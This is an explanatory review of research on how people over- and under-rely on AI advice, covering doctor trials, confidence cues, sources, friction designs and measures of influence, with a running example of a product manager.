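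Three doctors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. Participating doctors given only sound recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those given some altered ones averaged 73.3, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. Half of the second group's cases had sound recommendations, so the loss on the altered cases was probably larger than the difference between these averages.

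The trial compares bad advice with good advice, so the 14-point loss doesn't show that doctors with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have without AI. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included doctors without AI. They averaged 42.6 per cent, compared with 71.4 per cent for doctors with unaltered access to a language model. The two trials differed in their participants and perhaps in case difficulty, so we can't subtract one set of scores from the other.

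*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a study of 223 healthcare professionals that had such a baseline. The review reports that right advice helped considerably and wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce the harm from wrong advice. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so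 the benefit could be small or large.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that when a model's own answer was biased, doctors' second answers often stayed the same or got worse. The confidence interval for the effect's odds ratio runs from 6 to 5,868, so the study shows little more than the effect's direction.

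### Ignoring good advice

The same trials also show that doctors often fail to use good advice. In the earlier Pakistani trial, access to the language model raised doctors' scores by 27.5 points, but the model alone scored 11.5 points higher still. The doctors therefore gained about 70 per cent of what they would have gained by copying its answers.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 American trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. If the firm's managers used a model this way, a researcher who looked only for overreliance would find little to worry about and would miss the larger loss from good advice the managers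 didn't use.

The Pakistani doctors' training in AI may be one reason for the difference between the trials. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests something similar about the research in general. It also notes that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks. These may make a model working alone look better than it would in practice, because somebody has already questioned the patient and decided which facts to include.

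In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. But in 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person, which they called algorithm appreciation. The type of task seems to matter. Castelo and colleagues found more aversion for subjective tasks, such as predicting how a speed date will go, than for objective ones, such as predicting financial results.

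In recent experiments, people have been more likely to favour AI advice than to avoid it. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, often leaving themselves and others worse off. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers persuaded people 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for human advisers.

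Aversion and appreciation may partly describe the same people at different times. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants became averse after seeing mistakes. Students in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues relied heavily on the model from the beginning, and those with a bad adviser relied on it less as they learned about its mistakes. Without feedback, their reliance stayed high. If aversion usually develops this way, the kettle manager is more likely to become averse to a model's arithmetic, which she can check in a minute, than to its forecasts, which she may never be able to check.

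### Do the experiments exaggerate?

In many studies of overreliance, people make 20 to 50 similar decisions in a row, which might make them careless. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation from a list of five. An AI's prediction appeared above each biography, and one in every five predictions was wrong. Some people did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five.

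People worked faster as they went on, and agreed with more of the wrong predictions. In the single-session group, the fitted rate of agreement with wrong predictions rose from about 47 per cent in the first block of five to about 60 per cent in the last. Splitting the work into short sessions didn't reduce overreliance, which was, if anything, higher in the groups with several sessions. It rose there too when people also saw explanations of the predictions. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the short ones may have been just as tiresome. The experiment had too few people to show whether long series cause overreliance or whether people come to trust an AI over time.

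Tedium is a poor explanation for the chatbot results, because participants had only a few tasks each. Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles, Marcoccia and colleagues asked six questions, Jones and colleagues held five conversations with each student, and the doctors had six cases. In the experiment without feedback, students were no more likely to follow the model in later conversations than in earlier ones.

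People might also be more careful when more depends on their answer. *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) had crowd workers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Some were told their pay was fixed. Others were told they would lose part of a bonus for every mistake, 80 cents for some reviews and 10 cents for others. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews.

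The researchers conclude that high stakes made people use the advice more appropriately. With 80 cents at stake, people who were wrong at first accepted right advice more often than those on fixed pay did, and they resisted wrong advice about equally well. With only 10 cents at stake, they resisted it less well. But the effects were tiny, at about 0.02 on a scale from 0 (two groups overlap completely) to 1 (they don't overlap). Overall accuracy was 48 per cent with fixed pay and 49 per cent with the bonus. These results come from only 85 people and are weak evidence that stakes matter.

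In the larger experiments, money helped somewhat. Payment led the film trivia participants to seek less advice and give more right answers, and rewards combined with feedback more than doubled the rate at which puzzle solvers rejected wrong answers. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that holding people accountable for their accuracy reduced errors of commission with automated aids. People still followed some wrong advice under all of these incentives, which were small compared with a doctor's responsibility for a patient or a manager's for a product.

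Responsibility may not always make people more careful, either. Haduong and Smith cite a survey by Gazit and colleagues in which the pressure of responsibility overrode managers' logical reasoning and led to less appropriate reliance on AI. The survey asked managers how they would behave instead of observing them. But a manager who fears blame might well follow a model because it gives her a defence if the launch fails.

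### When AI is wrong one time in twenty

The most serious objection is that researchers made the advice wrong on purpose. Their experiments measure how people respond to a wrong answer, but not how often they get one. To estimate how often people adopt wrong answers in practice, we need to multiply the two rates. If an AI errs in 5 per cent of cases and users follow 80 per cent of its errors, then

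0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

and they adopt 4 wrong answers per 100. If they consult the AI on only half of their questions, and it errs equally often on those, the figure is 2.

Whether 4 in 100 is too many depends on how often they would be wrong without AI. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *w* the share of its wrong answers that a user follows, *r* the share of its right answers that she follows, and *u* her own error rate, which applies whenever she rejects the AI's answer. Her error rate with AI is then

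ew + [e(1 − w) + (1 − e)(1 − r)] × u

If *e* is 5 per cent, *w* is 80 per cent and *r* is 93 per cent, which is close to what Shaw and Nave found in their first experiment, this comes to 0.04 + 0.0765*u*.

| Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 4.8% |
| 2% | 4.2% |

The two rates are equal at about 4.3 per cent. Someone who would be wrong more often than that on her own makes fewer mistakes with the AI, even though she accepts most of its errors. An expert who would be wrong only 2 per cent of the time makes about twice as many mistakes with the AI as she would alone. The calculation assumes that her own error rate is the same for every question. If she and the AI tend to struggle with the same questions, she would have made some of the 4 adopted errors anyway.

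The puzzle experiments illustrate the same point with a far less reliable AI. Because the chatbot was wrong about half the time, average accuracy with it was about 51 per cent in the first experiment, compared with 46 per cent for people working alone. If people had behaved the same way whatever its error rate, access to it would have done more harm than good only if it was wrong on more than about 64 per cent of the puzzles. For people given rewards and feedback, who did better on their own, the threshold was about 47 per cent.

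The 5 per cent is an assumption, but doctors have measured a real error rate in cardiology. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists judged that 6.5 per cent of responses from AMIE, a medical AI system, contained clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements). If doctors had followed 80 per cent of these, they would have accepted hallucinations in about 5 of every 100 responses. In the trial, cardiologists overseeing AMIE usually caught the hallucinations, and together they and the system made fewer errors overall. The 80 per cent figure comes from people solving unfamiliar puzzles with a chatbot that gave the most tempting wrong answer, so it is probably too high for experts checking a report in their own field.

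A model's error rate may also affect the share of its errors that users follow, and the reverse may be true. The cockpit experiments suggest that people check a system less when it has been consistently reliable, and students in the experiments with feedback were most easily misled by a model that had always been right. As models improve, users may therefore follow a larger share of the remaining errors. This limits the benefit of the improvement but can't cancel it entirely, since users can't adopt more wrong answers than the model gives, which is 5 per 100 at a 5 per cent error rate.

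An average also doesn't show how much harm each error does. The kettle manager may gain a little from many good analyses and lose much more from one that leads her to order far too many kettles. Longer analyses also give her more chances to go wrong. If an analysis makes 20 claims, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 64 per cent. Most of those errors won't affect her decision. To estimate her own risk, she would need to check a sample of claims from analyses she has received, count the wrong ones she accepted, and work out which of those affected her decisions.

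## How people detect an unreliable answer that reads well

A fluent answer is well written, confident and easy to read, whether or not it is correct. The kettle manager can't check every claim in several pages of analysis, so she relies partly on how the claims read to decide which ones to doubt. She may notice how long an explanation is, how sure it sounds, whether it cites sources, whether it contradicts itself and whether it fits what she already believes. Several of these cues hardly differ between right and wrong answers, so they give her little help.

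### Planting errors among correct answers

To measure how well people spot errors, a researcher needs to know in advance which answers are right. The firm could take 40 questions about past products and prepare two analyses of each, one correct and one with an error that leads to the wrong answer. A coin toss decides which version each manager reads, and the manager then accepts or rejects the answer. Every question has both versions, which keeps the wrong answers from falling mainly on the hardest questions, as they did in the eardrum experiment by Hedman and colleagues.

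The correct versions matter as much as the wrong ones, because if every answer contained an error, a manager who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Suppose the managers accept 85 per cent of the right answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. The firm then warns them that AI makes mistakes, and the figures fall to 70 and 42 per cent. The managers now accept fewer wrong answers, but they also reject twice as many right ones. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from her readiness to say yes. It assumes that each answer gives the reader an impression of how credible it is, and that she accepts the answer if the impression is strong enough. If the impressions from right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres is her sensitivity:

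d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. A sensitivity of 0 means that she can't tell right answers from wrong ones. For the managers,

before the warning: d′ = 1.036 − 0.253 = 0.78

after the warning: d′ = 0.524 − (−0.202) = 0.73

The warning made them more cautious but no better at telling right from wrong.

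More caution can still be worthwhile if the AI is often wrong. In a test where 50 of 100 answers are wrong, the warning leads managers to accept 9 fewer wrong answers and 7.5 fewer right ones. If only 5 in 100 are wrong, they accept about 1 fewer wrong answer and 14 fewer right ones. A warning that looks helpful in a test with many planted errors could therefore do harm in ordinary use if errors are much rarer there.

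A single manager's sensitivity is hard to measure. If she judges 20 right and 20 wrong answers, and accepts 85 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her sensitivity is about −0.1 to 1.7. The firm would need to combine results from many managers to learn whether training or a new display had helped.

### What the model's own confidence reveals

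*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the probability the model assigned to each answer, which readers don't normally see. The three models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the models' usual explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

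The researchers scored the models' own probabilities and the readers' confidence by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers scored between 0.59 and 0.60. If the bell curves are a fair description, the scores correspond to sensitivities of about 1 for the models and a little over 0.3 for the readers. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations didn't convey most of it to readers.

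Steyvers and colleagues also measured calibration, or how closely confidence matches accuracy. They grouped answers by stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A reader who is 90 per cent sure of each of 100 answers, of which 55 are right, has a calibration error of 35 points. If she had said 55 per cent for each, her error would be zero, but she still could not tell which answers were wrong.

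Readers were overconfident in the models' answers to the multiple-choice questions. This was partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, and the models got only about half of them right. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Length and friendliness

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A model can usually write a plausible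 paragraph for a wrong answer, so a long explanation is little reason to believe the answer.

A friendly, conversational style has a similar effect. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask a chatbot a health question. The chatbot always gave false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar suggest that the style made people less inclined to think of the chatbot as a machine that lacks intuition and judgement.

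*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that a warmer style led people to agree with more of a chatbot's wrong answers, even though they had tools for checking facts. The chatbot was never right, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational style also makes people more willing to believe true answers.

How informative an answer seems can also mislead readers. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people rated models that argued for a conspiracy theory as more informative and collaborative than models that argued against one. They also came away trusting AI more.

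### Expressions of doubt

People pay close attention to how sure an answer sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 88 per cent of answers that began "I'm sure it's" and 4 per cent of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Small differences in wording also mattered. People relied on 84 per cent of answers that began "I'm pretty confident it's" but only 52 per cent of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's".

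A model's expressions of confidence help readers spot errors only if the model sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues simulated such a model by keeping only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Readers' calibration and AUC both improved in these cases, but their own answers became no more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. Similarly, a manager who learns to doubt a sales forecast needs another source for one.

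*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested expressions of doubt that were unrelated to whether an answer was correct. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI search tool, which was wrong on half of the questions. In two groups, a randomly chosen half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but").

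| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI, no doubt expressed | 89% | 33% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 89% | 40% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 90% | 48% |

First-person doubt appears to have helped people reject wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. But within the group that saw such doubt, people rejected more of both when an answer expressed it (52 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 44, and 11 per cent of right ones, compared with 7). Their sensitivity, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.3 either way, so the phrase made them warier of that answer but no more discerning.

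The group's advantage came partly from answers that expressed no doubt. When these were wrong, its members still answered correctly 44 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for people who never saw any doubt. Perhaps seeing doubt in a few answers reminded them that the AI could be wrong about anything. They also said they had searched the web more often when an answer expressed doubt. The people without AI, who did best on the questions the AI got wrong, said they had searched for 93 per cent of the questions, compared with 19 per cent for people given AI answers that expressed no doubt.

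### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of explanations and sources. They asked 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, and half of these answers were wrong. The researchers randomly gave each answer an explanation, three links, both or neither. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the sensitivity formula to their figures.

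| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |

Sensitivity is negative in the first two rows because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answer often seemed more likely to be right. Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources were more useful because they increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. But even with sources, people did only slightly better than chance.

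Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened one every time they could. When people clicked, they accepted 82 per cent of right answers and 63 per cent of wrong ones, for a sensitivity of 0.57. When they had links but didn't click, their sensitivity was about zero. Some of this difference may be because people who click differ from those who don't. People spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

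Some participants took the presence of an explanation or sources as evidence that an answer was correct. Twenty-eight said they had rejected answers for lacking an explanation, and 29 for lacking sources. Neither was a good reason, because Kim and colleagues had added both at random. The links were real and mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one could often discover that Theta was wrong. An invented or irrelevant citation would look just as reassuring to someone who didn't open it.

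Recording clicks is much more reliable than asking people whether they read the sources. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, participants with access to AI said they had based 64 to 72 per cent of their answers on the linked sources, depending on the group, but they clicked a link for only 31 to 35 per cent of the questions. One participant explained that the title of a link had seemed like enough confirmation.

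Contradictions are a better cue than length or tone. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, but none of its explanations for right answers did. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or about half. People accepted wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

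A contradiction is therefore a strong reason to doubt an answer, though most people missed or ignored it. Finding no contradiction is only a weak reason to believe an answer, because nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were consistent. If right and wrong answers are equally common, finding no contradiction raises the odds that an answer is right from even to just 4 to 3.

Questioning the model further may only make people more confident. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then answered them again after sending follow-up prompts, such as asking why it might be wrong. They changed only 3 of 47 answers, all for the better, but became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in 8. One reason they gave for becoming more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated itself. Asking a different system may be more useful. Yazan and colleagues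 found that people who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, though they may also be more careful in other ways.

### Arguments for both sides

Researchers have also tried having a model generate arguments against its own answers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers, 16 for each type of help, to judge whether claims were true. The AI, an early version of ChatGPT, gave the right verdict in its explanations for 78 per cent of claims.

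| Help provided | Correct when the explanation was right | Correct when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed that the wrong ones needed a closer look. When they did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself.

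Seeing arguments for both sides greatly reduced the harm from wrong explanations, but it also removed much of the benefit of right ones, because the model could often argue convincingly for the false side. If we count people as accepting the single explanation whenever they reached the same verdict, their sensitivity was 0.74 with one explanation and 0.76 with two opposing arguments. The second argument had almost the same effect as the warning in the firm's test. People's sensitivity was 0.91 with the Wikipedia passages, but reading them took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the explanation. With so few people, even that higher sensitivity is uncertain.

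### When checking is worth the effort

People may accept a wrong answer because they decided checking it would take too long. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

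The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. For some people, it also highlighted its route, which went through a wall whenever the exit was wrong. Checking the route was much easier than solving a large maze, but saved little effort on a small one. As predicted, highlighting reduced overreliance on the largest mazes and had no detectable effect on small ones. It also had no detectable effect on medium mazes, where the researchers had expected it to help.

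The form of the explanation also affected how often people accepted the AI's mistakes. When the AI described the same route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted its mistakes about as often as when it gave no explanation. When the highlighting turned blue after going through a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

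A language model's explanation of a wrong answer rarely contains anything as obvious as a line through a wall. To make checking cheaper, the kettle manager can ask for the exact sentence that supports each important figure and for the arithmetic behind each total. She can also estimate which checks are worth making. Suppose a claim has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, a check would expose the error four times out of five, and acting on the error would cost £5,000. The check then saves an average of

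0.05 × 0.8 × £5,000 = £200

That easily justifies ten minutes with the source. If the error would cost only £50, the check saves £2, so she can sensibly skip it.

Many people don't check an answer even when they are offered a way to. Liao and Sundar showed some people a small icon warning that the chatbot's information might be wrong. Others got a button for checking the information, which some could ignore and the rest had to click before continuing. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, not among those who saw just the icon. Nearly half of those who could ignore the button clicked it. Yazan and colleagues found that some people always checked and others never did, so an average rate of checking could hide a group of employees who check nothing.

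### Making people slow down

Designers can also add friction, meaning steps that make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar. Some people had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

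All three designs aimed to make people think before they had an answer to copy. Together, they reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation at once, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a firm that chose software based on staff preference might reject the version that best reduces overreliance. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than people who don't.

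Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that these designs also made people rely less on correct suggestions. The designs therefore worked at least partly by making people more cautious, and the drop in overreliance alone doesn't show that people got better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) slowed people down only when they seemed to need it. Participants solved 30 problems with a simulated AI, answering before and after seeing its advice. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When trust was above 8, the software made some participants wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could give a final answer.

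The researchers added the share of wrong advice that people accepted to the share of right advice that they rejected. When people are more cautious, they accept less wrong advice but tend to reject more right advice, so a fall in the total is better evidence of improved judgement than a fall in overreliance alone. In a test with science questions, the pauses reduced the total and improved accuracy when trust was high.

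When trust was low, showing a ten-second message that the AI was thinking before it gave its advice did not help. The message may have failed because people had no advice to consider yet, but it also had a different purpose, to make distrustful people take the advice more seriously.

A short note on why the AI might be wrong also reduced overreliance and improved accuracy among people with high trust, but it helped less when it accompanied every answer. Knowing when trust is high is difficult in practice. The researchers could not reliably infer it from people's behavior, so the software would have to keep asking users about it.

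### Expertise and errors with no source to open

Readers can usefully check an answer against their existing beliefs only if they know the subject. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, most people were not experts in the multiple-choice topics. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Si and colleagues found that people who rejected a correct explanation were usually relying on their own knowledge or guessing. One person relied on a memory of touring Alcatraz and got the answer wrong.

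Experts have better grounds for disagreeing with an AI, and the very experienced radiologists resisted more wrong suggestions than inexperienced ones did. But experts' trust in the system still affects whether they accept its answers. In *Adjust for Trust*, doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. When their own diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted 26 per cent of its misdiagnoses if their trust was high and 8 per cent if it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise. Expertise is also limited to a subject. The kettle manager may immediately spot a wrong claim about a retailer but not know whether a statement about electrical safety rules is true.

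Readers who open a source can catch a false statement of fact, but they may still miss faulty reasoning. In one case, Si and colleagues told ChatGPT to argue against the claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons and has been visited by only one spacecraft, which was true when they ran the experiment. ChatGPT correctly reported proposals for future missions, then concluded that more than one spacecraft must have visited already. A reader who looked up the proposals would have found that they existed, even though they didn't support the conclusion.

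The analysis of the kettle could contain the same kind of mistake. It may correctly report that a rival is withdrawing its kettle, and then conclude that the rival's customers will buy the manager's instead. But the rival may be withdrawing it because people are buying fewer kettles. To catch this, the manager should ask whether the conclusion could be false even if every fact in the analysis were true.

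An omission, such as a missing safety standard, is even harder to notice, because every statement in the analysis may be accurate and every link may work. The manager's best way to catch one is to check the analysis against a list of topics she wrote before reading it, or to ask a colleague who knows what it should cover.

To test how often its managers notice omissions, the firm can remove an important paragraph from some analyses, leave others complete, and ask the managers whether anything important is missing and, if so, what. It needs the complete versions because a cautious manager might say every analysis has left something out.

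## Tracing influence in long texts, conversations and workplaces

Most of the measures described so far work best when an AI gives one answer and the user accepts or rejects it. The kettle manager usually has a longer exchange with the model. She asks about launch dates, reads a two-page answer, disputes a price and asks for a shorter version. By the end she may have kept the section on rivals, rejected the demand forecast and begun to wonder whether the firm should make kettles.

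Ibrahim and colleagues explain why counts of agreement and switching fail here. A conversation has no single moment of decision, so influence can build up over many exchanges. Users can also accept some parts of a long answer and reject others. And people use the same model for everything from looking up facts to choosing a career, so no one definition of a good result fits every use. If the model's argument convinces someone who then ignores its recommendation, the switch fraction would miss that influence. The weight of advice can't be calculated if the analysis contains no number.

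Ibrahim and colleagues propose several substitutes. Each can miss something important.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | How much the wording changed between a draft and the final text | A one-word change that reverses the plan |
| Similarity of meaning | How close the final text is to the AI's in content | Whether the writer already had the same idea |
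| Adoption over a session | Which suggestions the user takes up, exchange by exchange | Options she never considered because the model left them out |
| Source clicks | Whether she opened the evidence | Checks she made elsewhere, and links she opened without reading |
| Delayed outcomes | Whether she reached her goal | Whether she would have reached it anyway |

### One memo, three revisions

Suppose the manager drafts a one-sentence memo before she opens the analysis: "Launch in March with an ordinary first run, because two retailers have asked for a kettle." The main finding of the analysis is "Demand is robust, but the safety certificate will not arrive before May, so a March launch is risky."

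The table shows three ways she might revise the memo. Edit distance is the smallest number of words she would have to add, remove or replace, divided by the length of the longer version. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both the memo and the analysis, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Memo | Edit distance from the draft | Word overlap with the analysis | Plan |
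|---|---|---|---|
| The draft | 0 | 0.10 | March |
| "Demand is robust, so launch in March…" (the rest as before) | 0.20 | 0.23 | March |
| "Launch in June…" (the rest as before) | 0.06 | 0.06 | June |
| "Before we set a launch date, ask when the safety certificate will arrive." | 1.00 | 0.36 | Undecided |

In the first revision, she copies a phrase about something she already believed, and her plan stays the same. In the second, she delays the launch by three months because of the news about the certificate, but changes only one word. Her text now shares less wording with the analysis, because "March" was one of the few words they had in common. In the third, the analysis has led her to replace her question with a different one, so she has neither kept her answer nor switched to the model's.

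Software that compares meaning can recognise the same idea in different words, but it would probably rate the June memo as almost identical to the draft, since only the month differs.

The manager can learn more by splitting the memo into its claims and plans, and noting where each came from and whether she already knew it. For the June memo, she would write that the date changed because of the certificate, which she first read about in the analysis. Her account of her reasons could be wrong, but the dated draft at least shows the earlier plan.

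### Traces in text that nobody copied

Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, reports that Stanford University researchers found people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. A search for copied sentences would therefore miss much of what people take from a model.

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, looked for subtler traces in the writing of 47 people. Everyone read a short story by O. Henry in which a policeman discovers that the old friend he has arranged to meet is a wanted man. They then wrote two pieces, one judging whether the friend was wise to keep the appointment and one retelling the final scene from the policeman's point of view. Each person saw an AI suggestion for only one piece, either a complete answer for the first or a bullet-point outline for the second.

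The researchers compared every piece with the AI's suggestion, including pieces by people who had never seen it. Those people's pieces show how similar the writing would have been without the suggestion.

| Similarity to the AI's suggestion | Writers who had not seen it | Writers who had |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Sentiment | 0.040 | 0.092 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 |

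The scales differ, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. The rises in wording, structure and sentiment were statistically significant, although the rise in wording only barely was. The rise in meaning could be due to chance. Welzel and Vincent treat all four results as exploratory because they tested several related measures on a small group.

People who had read the suggestion scored 0.676 for meaning, only slightly above the 0.642 scored by people who had not. Both groups were writing about the same story, so a high score alone does not show heavy influence. The measure of structure compares words labelled by their grammatical class, so it could easily miss a writer who borrowed the order of the AI's argument and put it in her own words.

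Most of the effect came from the complete answer. With the outline, only sentiment moved detectably closer to the AI's. Yet 22 people said they had used the outline, compared with 15 who said they had used the complete answer. An outline offers ideas to follow but few words to copy, so these measures may have missed much of its influence. The tasks also differed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the outline from the effect of writing fiction.

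Of the 37 people who said they had used a suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction and 10 mentioned wording. People said they would have written 28 of the 47 AI-assisted pieces differently without the suggestion. They could only guess what they would have written, but their answers suggest that ideas mattered at least as much as wording.

Welzel and Vincent measured what they call adoption, which they distinguish from overreliance. They had checked that the suggestions were accurate, but they did not test whether using them made the writing better or worse. A manager whose memo closely resembles a sound AI analysis may have been right to use it.

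The researchers also built an editor that shows writers how similar their text is to the AI's as they type, and tried it with four students. One tried to lower the scores, while another saw a low score and concluded that they could rely on the AI more. If a firm judged its managers by such a score, they would probably reword their memos but keep the plans the AI suggested.

### Following a conversation to its outcome

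For longer exchanges, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking what a user adopts at each turn and whether early suggestions anchor later decisions. Suppose the manager starts by asking whether to launch in March. The model mentions a regional trial in its second reply, and by the tenth exchange she is choosing towns for it. The idea of a trial came from the model, even if she picked every town herself.

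A researcher can mark in the transcript who first raised each option. A control group of managers working without the model would show how many think of a trial anyway.

The transcript may also show whether she opened sources and what she asked next. Ibrahim and colleagues regard heavy reliance with little checking as a possible sign of overreliance, even when ordinary measures show no problem. A manager who has accepted 30 correct figures without opening a link has made no mistakes yet, but she has no way to notice when a figure is wrong.

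Their boldest proposal is to judge reliance by its outcome. Someone overrelies if she uses the model and doesn't get the result she wanted, and underrelies if she fails without the model but could have succeeded only by using it. Researchers can then study matters with no agreed right answer, such as career advice, if they wait long enough to see the consequences.

The definition has the same weakness that Fok and Weld found in other ways of judging reliance by its outcome. If a warehouse fire ruins the kettle launch, the manager counts as having overrelied on the analysis, even if the analysis was excellent. Identifying underreliance also requires knowing what would have happened if she had used the model, which nobody observes. Outcomes are more informative when researchers compare groups chosen at random.

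### Do people act on a chatbot's advice?

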